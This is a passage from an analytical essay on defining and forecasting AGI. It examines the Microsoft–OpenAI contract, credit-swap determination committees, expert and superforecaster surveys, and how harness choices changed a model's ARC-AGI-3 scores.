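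That calculation relies on a very optimistic sales forecast, because a 20 percent share comes to $135 billion only if revenue totals $675 billion. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $70 billion a year, it would owe about $65 billion by the end of 2030, and the break-even chance would fall to about 42 percent. Even 42 percent seems high for the chance of an immediate verdict from a panel that Microsoft had helped to negotiate.

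Microsoft must have had other reasons to accept. It stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and because it owns about 27 percent of the company, it benefits if OpenAI keeps more of its money. Foley interviewed analysts at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, who mentioned Microsoft's growing work with OpenAI's rival Anthropic and regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

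The companies also had room to argue about what counted as a "stateless" use of the API. Until April, Azure was the exclusive host only for stateless uses, in which software sends a request, gets an answer and the connection ends. Amazon's deal covered "stateful" uses, in which the system remembers earlier work. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. The April terms made the distinction irrelevant, along with most of the arguments about AGI.

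The weakness of using dates is that they don't change in response to events. If OpenAI builds a machine in 2027 that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, Microsoft can use it for another five years, provided OpenAI releases it as a product. The 2019 clause was supposed to prevent that by keeping AGI out of the hands of a single giant company. OpenAI can now license the same machine to Microsoft's competitors, which reduces the danger of one company controlling it. But the nonprofit has given up its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft, and the published terms include no substitute.

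### Why credit default swaps kept their committees

Financial markets still use a panel to decide whether a trigger that is also open to dispute has been met. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out when a company or country defaults on its debt, so a bondholder can use one as insurance. It isn't always clear whether a default has occurred, for example when a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept new bonds on worse terms.

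Since 2009, Determinations Committees have decided these cases. According to the *Summary of Report on the Function, Governance and Membership* (2024) from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), regulators encouraged the committees so that the market could settle its swaps through one standard auction. The members are major market participants, and they vote on whether a default or another "credit event" has happened. Unlike the AGI panel, they work from published definitions, and the committees also have their own operating rules.

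The committees have drawn complaints even though their rules are public. ISDA hired the law firm Linklaters to review the committees, and Linklaters took evidence from nine committee members, two clearing houses and five regulators, among others, according to Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review*. ISDA's *Market Consultation on Issues and Solutions from the Independent Review* (2024) lists the significant problems as conflicts of interest, the committees' make-up, their governance, and representation and transparency. a16z crypto adds that critics have accused the committees of inconsistent rulings, and compares the process to the token votes on Polymarket.

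Market participants chose to reform the committees. BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reports broad support for a separate governing body, more openness about decisions and up to three independent members. The governing body followed in July 2025. In June 2026 S&P Global became the committees' independent administrator, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news service. ISDA had previously served as their non-voting secretary. These changes came after the committees had ruled on credit events for well over a decade. The AGI panel would have had no earlier cases to learn from and might have ruled only once.

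The committees also have an easier job than a panel ruling on whether a machine outperforms humans at most work would have had. A missed payment has a due date and leaves bank records, and a bankruptcy leaves court papers. The committees still face accusations of bias and inconsistency, so the panel would have faced worse.

a16z crypto proposes replacing human judges with a language model. The people who write a contract would choose a particular model and prompt in advance, so that everyone could inspect the judge before betting, and nobody could bribe it. This would suit the AGI clause badly. OpenAI could have run the same model on draft after draft of its declaration until the answer came back Yes. The model would also have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies' definition was the weakest part of the arrangement.

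Swap traders accept imperfect committees partly because they can't easily renegotiate. One default can affect contracts among many firms, so the market needs a single ruling that binds them all, which ISDA (2024) presents as essential for clearing houses to work. Microsoft and OpenAI were only two companies, and they rewrote their contract twice in six months.

A fixed payment date would also be useless to a bondholder who buys a credit default swap, because she wants money if the borrower defaults. Microsoft, however, wanted a return on its investment and several years' use of OpenAI's models, and neither required anyone to know whether AGI had arrived.

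## Questions settled by expert judgment

Microsoft and OpenAI never published the rules for their AGI panel, so outsiders could only guess how it would vote. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people to predict a more clearly described verdict. In 2022 the judge was one philosopher, and in 2026 it was a majority of the institute's own panel.

### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

The institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks lasted four months. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Two of the questions were about AGI, according to the account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

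One question asked when a single system would first pass Barnett's four tests, with Anthony's Atari game replacing the model Ferrari. The other asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
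| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for the tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90 percent interval for the tests | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Both groups seem to have expected a system to pass the tests before Bostrom was convinced. If the probabilities rise in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, the probability superforecasters gave to an affirmation reaches 50 percent in about 2077, 17 years after their median date for the tests. The experts' probability reaches 50 percent in about 2056, ten years after their median date. These are rough figures from small groups. At most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of them worked in the field. Still, the order makes sense, because a system could pass four fixed tests and lack much of what a philosopher would expect of general intelligence.

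The 2100 figures are odd because Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be 127 by then. Forecasters may have assumed that someone would stand in for him, or that AGI would advance medicine enough to keep him alive. More likely, many of them treated his name as shorthand for "AGI exists". In that case, naming a judge did little to make the question precise, since each forecaster was using their own definition of AGI.

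A follow-up survey defined AGI differently again, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, and the median expert gave 25 percent. Both figures are lower than the chances the same groups gave to an affirmation from Bostrom by 2050, even though the deadline is twenty years later.

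Forecasters may have thought that Bostrom would accept much less than full substitution. The samples also differ. The follow-up was answered by 78 superforecasters and the Bostrom question by at most 32, and those who chose to forecast Bostrom's view may have been more excited about AI. Forecasters in the follow-up had no reward for accuracy and no team discussion. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, which should have pushed the answers up.

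The choice of forecasters mattered at least as much as the choice of tests. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for Barnett's question was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' date, even though Barnett's question included the robot test and their list had no such test. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Experts in the field had given it 8.6 percent. Solving Olympiad problems is far short of AGI, but the miss is a good reason not to rely on the 1 percent forecast for 2030.

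### A majority of the panel

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they expected this to happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to:

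- outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged against how people performed in 2025;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition fills several gaps in OpenAI's Charter. It specifies which humans the system has to beat and which work counts, and the 2025 baseline stops the comparison from moving as workers improve with AI's help. The price limit excludes demonstrations that no employer would pay for. If an accountant's work costs $60 an hour, a system could cost up to $300 for the same output. But a system that beats accountants at six times their price would fail the condition, then meet it after a price cut with no change in ability.

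Because the definition includes the word "every", a machine would not be AGI if the best tenth of psychotherapists still outperformed it, however well it did everyone else's job. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes the event as a commercial system beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This drops the requirement to cover every occupation, but "top human performance" is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Panelists could therefore vote differently depending on whether they remembered the footnote or the full definition.

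The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If a majority does agree, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

### What a median of 2050 means

It is easy to read these results as "experts give AGI an even chance by 2050", but the 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees at some point this century. Write A for that agreement and T for its year. Then

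P(T ≤ 2050) = P(A) × P(T ≤ 2050 | A) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the published one.

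These figures are approximate because they multiply two group medians. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement this century at 50, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 30, 70 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50, which multiply to 40 percent. But each panelist's own two answers multiply to 15, 56 and 47.5 percent, with a median of 47.5. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

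The remaining 20 percent covers several outcomes. AGI might never arrive, perhaps because of a physical limit, or it might arrive after 2100 or without a majority recognising it. The panel might also stop meeting, for example because its research grant lapsed. The figure is therefore of little use for judging whether AGI is possible.

The same survey suggests that the definition is stricter than what most people care about. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance to an impact comparable to agriculture's and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. The total, 35 percent, is well above the 20 percent for AGI by 2039. The 35 percent is based on averages and the 20 percent on medians, so a few very high answers could explain part of the difference. But a good number of panelists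 probably expect AI to change the world as much as farming did before a majority agrees that it is AGI.

### Seventy years between two wordings

A panel's verdict also depends on how its members read the definition, and surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter. The research group AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. It asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents are asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

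The two descriptions should produce almost the same date. A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job. If anything, full automation of jobs should come slightly earlier, since a few tasks may not be part of any job. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50 percent.

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
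| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, called the two questions "logically similar". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) described the 2023 gap as surprising. Different people answered each question, so the gap could have arisen without anyone contradicting themselves. But it is very unlikely to be chance, because it appeared in four surveys and 774 researchers answered the occupation question in 2023.

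The order of the questions may be partly responsible. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Considering these jobs may have made it easier to think of others that are hard to automate, while "every task" is abstract enough to pass over quickly. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents may still have imagined real workplaces.

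In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents expected machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, for two generations before they could take over every job. Such a long gap is hard to believe, which suggests that respondents gave at least one set of answers without thinking carefully about the definition.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as a framing effect but misstates the definition of high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts asked about every task, and required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Under the review's wording a long gap would be reasonable, because most professions could be automated decades before the last few. The actual gap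 is between forecasts for all tasks and forecasts for all occupations.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less at those venues than they used to. The answers also predate nearly two years of new models, so the same people might now give a date earlier than 2042. That date is also the earlier of two, so quoting it alone leaves out the later one.

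AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines the answers to both question wordings in the 2023 data, which gives a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better than a median, though this 55-year range mixes uncertainty about AI with the effect of the question's wording.

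The institute's definition of AGI refers to both occupations and tasks, so panelists could disagree about the same machine. One who thinks mainly about tasks might be ready to vote Yes long before one who goes through the professions one at a time.

### Forecasting a vote

Respondents to the institute's question must predict what other people will say, and this has already caused confusion. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of its panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" from three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. Its report then stated that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that the predicted share of panelists who will choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario.

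In titotal's example, a respondent believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would say "rapid" 90 percent of the time if it happened and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. She should then put the chance of that verdict at

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

The institute corrected its report. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal doubts that this forecaster was the only one, so it is unclear what the 23 percent measures.

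The AGI question is better because it asks directly for the probability of a majority. But like the price of an announcement contract, the answer mixes views about machines with views about whoever gives the verdict. With the same assumptions about the panel's mistakes, a respondent who answers 80 percent must put the chance of AGI at about 86 percent. Another respondent who is certain that AGI will arrive this century, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the panel will deny it, would also answer 80 percent.

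Ezra Karger of the institute defended this kind of question for two reasons. First, the institute can score predictions of a vote, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. Second, he trusts the group more than any single member. In his example, a stubborn panelist named Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, but Bob's prediction of his colleagues' answers is still useful.

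Forecasts of a panel's vote can be scored once the vote is held, which is a good reason to ask about a vote in 2030. This reason is much weaker for AGI, because a vote around 2050 would produce no scores for a quarter of a century. titotal suggests asking respondents for their own probability as well as their prediction of the panel's verdict. This would add one line to the survey, and the difference between the two answers would show how much respondents trust the panel.

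### Judges, tests and moving standards

The best argument for human judges is that they can use evidence that no list of tests anticipated. They could allow for errors in MMLU's answer key, and they wouldn't need a video of a robot assembling a model Ferrari before reaching a decision.

But panelists' standards can change without anyone intending it. Checking the institute's definition properly would mean comparing a system with top professionals in hundreds of occupations, and nobody is likely to do that before each vote. Panelists would instead rely on their impressions, which depend on what they are used to. The 2025 baseline fixes the level of human performance, but not how much proof a panelist will require. The panel's membership will also change, so most of the people who vote in 2050 will not have made the forecast in 2026.

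Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, using a looser definition of AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. In total, 66 percent thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years, compared with the institute's median of 2050. A small media poll is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it shows how much the voting rule matters. If these 103 people decided the outcome, a question that required a fifth of them to agree that AGI exists would have resolved, while one that required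 a majority would still be open.

Tests need interpreters too, as supporters of expert judgment can point out. Metaculus administrators had to decide what a Loebner silver medal implies about the judges, and both Anthony and Barnett provide for a three-person committee if one is needed. But these interpreters usually face narrower questions. People who disagree about whether an agent explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* can watch the recording, which isn't an option when they disagree about whether a system is better than nine out of ten architects.

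The price condition in the institute's definition is closer to the first kind of question, because an invoice can settle it. The 90 percent condition could become more like that if the institute tested a random sample of occupations before a vote, so that panelists at least had the same results to judge from.

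## What arguments over the criteria show about the concept of AGI

In October 2026, forecasts for the arrival of AGI included September 2027 on one Metaculus page, November 2030 on another, and 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The table lists these questions alongside the bet, the market contracts and the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement.

| Case | Proxy | Who decides | Who gains | Could be met without AGI if | Could be missed with AGI if | Latest forecast |
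|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony's "weakly general" AI | Four tests, one an Atari game | Metaculus, or Anthony and two experts | Forecasters, in points only | a developer trains one network on those tasks | nobody runs the game | September 2027 |
| Barnett's "first general" AI | Conversation, exams, code and a model car | Metaculus, or Barnett and two experts | Forecasters, in points only | a robot rehearses one kit | robot hands lag behind | November 2030 |
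| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two-hour conversations | Three judges whom a committee picks | Yes: Kurzweil's charity. No: Kapor's | a machine only imitates people well | nobody enters a machine willing to lie | 52% or 85% by 2029 (late 2025) |
| OpenAI announcement contracts | OpenAI's own statement | Kalshi staff or Polymarket's token voters | Traders on either side | OpenAI exaggerates | executives only hint | 5% or 13% by the end of 2026 (June) |
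| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2019 wording | Outperforming humans at most valuable work | OpenAI's board, later an expert panel | Yes: OpenAI. No: Microsoft | the board accepts a weak case | OpenAI avoids a fight with Microsoft | None |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, profit definition | Ability to earn investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | Yes: OpenAI. No: Microsoft | a narrow product sells very well | competitors push prices down | None |
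| Forecasting Research Institute | A majority vote | The institute's panelists | Nobody directly | panelists vote on impressions | one occupation holds out | 2050, if it happens this century |

The column on who gains matters because a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from it, even though that doesn't make it false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes auditing every definition of AGI for who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. The 2019 contract does worst on this audit, since OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to gain from a Yes and would have decided whether the definition was met. The Metaculus questions do better because no money depends on them, although Anthony and Barnett would each sit on the committee that interprets his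 own question.

### Why the dates lie decades apart

Some of the spread has little to do with machines' abilities. Anthony's question may not resolve until somebody runs a test, and the announcement prices depend on what executives choose to say. The institute's 2050 estimate leaves out the chance that its panel does not agree this century. Most of the rest of the spread probably comes from how hard each definition is to meet.

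Suppose two forecasters agree on the year AI will overtake professionals in each of ten occupations, and that the (invented) years are 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2037, 2044 and 2058. If AGI means beating professionals in most of the ten, it arrives in 2031. If it means nine of the ten, it arrives in 2044, and if it means all of them, in 2058. The forecasters could therefore publish dates 27 years apart solely because they define AGI differently.

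The gap is this wide only because progress is uneven. If AI overtook people in all ten occupations between 2029 and 2031, the three definitions would give dates within two years of each other. Toner gives this as the reason the choice of definition used to matter so little. AI Impacts' surveys are the best evidence that wording alone can produce such a gap, because researchers from the same population answered 2042 when asked about every task and 2098 when asked about every occupation.

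Aguilera Briones used six approaches to defining AGI to assess the same claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the ability to learn new skills. The economic approach was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last approach doesn't treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. One person chose the approaches and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge. A second scorer or newer models would still be unlikely to make all six agree.

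### Three kinds of dispute

People who argue about these criteria are often arguing about different things. Some disputes are about whether a result met the wording, such as whether GPT-4.5's five-minute chats with ordinary participants meet Anthony's "Loebner silver" standard. Both sides can accept its 73 percent pass rate and still disagree. An administrator can settle the dispute by ruling on the wording, and a better-written question would have avoided it.

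Even a published number can change, however. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, meaning how often it made things up, was listed as 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. The answer to a question with a 3 percent threshold would have depended on when the administrator opened the page.

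Other disputes are about whether a criterion captures what people mean by AGI. Even if Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on exactly how much a system could earn, critics would still have said that being able to earn $100 billion didn't make it AGI. *A Definition of AGI* rejects the profit definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. An audit can't resolve that objection, so the only remedy is to decide what the criterion is meant to measure and choose a different proxy.

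The remaining disputes are about what counts as the system. Few people worried about this when the system was just a chess program. It became important once the same AI model could score very differently depending on the software around it. The clearest case so far came on the day OpenAI launched Astra.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people.

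ARC Prize published two sets of results for Astra on the same day, each using a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls the model's inputs, tools and memory. Both sets come from the semi-private version of the benchmark.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
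|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward, but it has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

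Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, probably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before each move. The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels also came from the Provider Adapter.

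OpenAI had made the case for this arrangement five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

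OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is good. Human players remember their earlier thoughts, and they would play badly too if they kept only a few notes between moves. ARC Prize reasonably answers that a shared interface is the only way to compare models from different companies. It also points out that it can't see the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

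Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits that it made the same mistake and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 and 7.8 percent. A forecasting question on whether any model would reach 90 percent in 2026 could have resolved either way from a single web page if it did not name a harness.

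Other harnesses make it harder to decide what counts as part of the system. With one that Nvidia built, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level, according to The Next Web. Another, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then modelled the patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

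A sensible rule would count a model's memory of its own reasoning as part of the system, but not anything that engineers wrote with these games in mind. Programs that the model writes during the test are harder to classify, and Anthony's panel would face this problem if a model wrote its own software to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*. Question writers could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring a single harness for all the tasks, fixed before anyone sees them. Neither Anthony's nor Barnett's "unified" condition covers this.

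### Has anyone moved the goalposts?

*A Definition of AGI* criticizes the term as "a constantly moving goalpost", a familiar complaint. When a machine passes a test that was supposed to require intelligence, people say the test never showed intelligence. It can be hard for an observer to tell whether they are unfairly changing the standard or the test was a poor proxy.

People can honestly decline to call a system AGI after it passes a test, because a test may be much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of hangman. A model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, but one that can may also be far from AGI. Suppose an AGI would pass some test 99 percent of the time and other systems would pass it half the time. Someone who starts out thinking a system has a 10 percent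 chance of being AGI should lower that to about 0.2 percent if it fails, and raise it only to 18 percent if it passes.

That defence would excuse almost anything if people could invoke it afterwards, so what they said beforehand matters. ARC Prize does well here. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it on the Provider Adapter. The core of its definition of AGI is fixed, as the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, although building a harder benchmark whenever models catch up can look like moving the goalposts. It also admitted that it had expected the number of actions to remain a dividing line between people and AI, and that Astra had proved it wrong.

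Anthony's record is good too. He had conceded from the start that his tests set a lower bar, and he left them as they were, so the change of title to "weakly general" AI does not seem to be a retreat in the face of better language models.

A critic who calls a test a poor proxy should be able to name something the test was meant to predict that the machine can't do. Todd did this in *Do we already have AGI?* by pointing out that leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game, which is far easier and better defined than most office jobs. That was a fair objection, but it no longer holds. OpenAI's July post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* using only what it could see on the screen. Todd had other examples, including original research and running a company, so this result doesn't refute him. But a critic who replaces each failed example with a new one without becoming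 any less confident is probably moving the goalposts.

Older definitions also help show which criteria are new. The term AGI caught on in 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a book. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes his loose definition, which required some self-understanding, autonomy, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. People who say that today's models fall short because they don't keep learning after training are therefore applying one of the original criteria, but the requirement that AGI make a profit was added later.

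People can also loosen their criteria for AGI. When the economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 model to be AGI in 2025, he added a day later that he didn't mind if others disagreed. The post about hangman predicts that some people who forecast AGI within five years will avoid admitting a mistake by declaring that it has arrived. The same test should apply to them, namely whether they said in advance what would count as AGI.

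### AGI by degrees

Some researchers think that a single yes-or-no threshold causes much of the trouble. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, which rate a system's performance and the breadth of its abilities separately. According to Aguilera Briones, the scheme placed the leading language models at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

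*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives AI systems a percentage score instead of sorting them into levels. Its ten areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The tests are deliberately ordinary. An evaluator might ask a system to recall a story after a delay, find the way through a maze or say which of two notes is higher.

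GPT-5 scored 57 percent (58 in the copy on Manifold), but its results were very uneven. It got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems, 4 for vision and none for storing new long-term memories. As of August 2026, the project's website appeared to list only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there seems to be no official score for Astra or its rivals. Evaluators grade the tasks by hand, and the paper acknowledges that different people could reach different totals.

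A total can also hide a serious weakness. The paper warns that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix the problem with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score drags down the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80 and a reported geometric mean of 6.3.

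That correction isn't much help because the result depends so heavily on the number that replaces a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so the 6.3 must come from replacing the zero with a tiny number, about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given about 40. Without any replacement, GPT-5 would score zero overall because it scores zero on memory. Grading mostly turns arguments about AGI into arguments about weights and averages, but it does show readers what a system can't do.

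### Already here?

In February 2026 four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they said that general intelligence needn't be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability, because no individual person meets the first two conditions and the other two describe something other than general intelligence.

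They describe three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. They argue that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

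Their strongest argument is the comparison with individual people. A forecaster who requires a score of 90 percent across 57 academic subjects, or a vote that machines beat top professionals in every office job, is asking for more than general intelligence in the ordinary sense. They also reject the robot test because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent.

Philosophers objected to the argument by Chen and colleagues in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then call it biased to include tasks that involve controlling a body. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible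 input would behave well without being intelligent. Will Conner thought the paper dealt too briefly with the view that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. It had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answers when asked.

Maudlin's point matters less to forecasters than to philosophers, since a lookup table that could do everyone's job would change the world just as much. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, raises a more relevant objection when it says that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system could be generally intelligent in the article's sense and still fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The article also says that there is "no 'bright line' test" and that any exact threshold is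 arbitrary. If that is right, no question about the date of AGI has a correct answer for a resolver to find.

### No milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reach a similar conclusion with a very different argument. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor sudden, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

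They sort definitions into those based on a system's effects, its inner workings and its behaviour in tests. Most people care about effects, but these depend on the world as well as the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it experiment on patients, which they say we shouldn't do. They therefore call it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether a system meets the Charter's definition. Inner workings are hard to observe, and companies can train systems to do well on tests without making them useful.

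The argument explains much of the trouble in the table at the start of this section, and why sensible people disagree about the same model, since each has different work in mind. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post, relies partly on its author's experience of giving a model more programming than a junior engineer could manage. A nurse or a travel agent might have seen nothing comparable.

Their strongest claim goes too far. They wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would have "no implications for businesses", but at the time Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's new system if OpenAI had made such a declaration. Contracts can attach large consequences to a vaguely defined event. The two companies spent the following year removing those consequences, so the claim is now much closer to the truth.

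AGI could also be worth forecasting even if it has no exact date. Nobody can name the day a country became industrialised, but an economist in 1800 could have made a useful forecast of how many people would work in factories by 1900. AGI forecasters could similarly ask about a broad range of years, or about effects that statisticians already measure.

### GDPval and the Charter's wording

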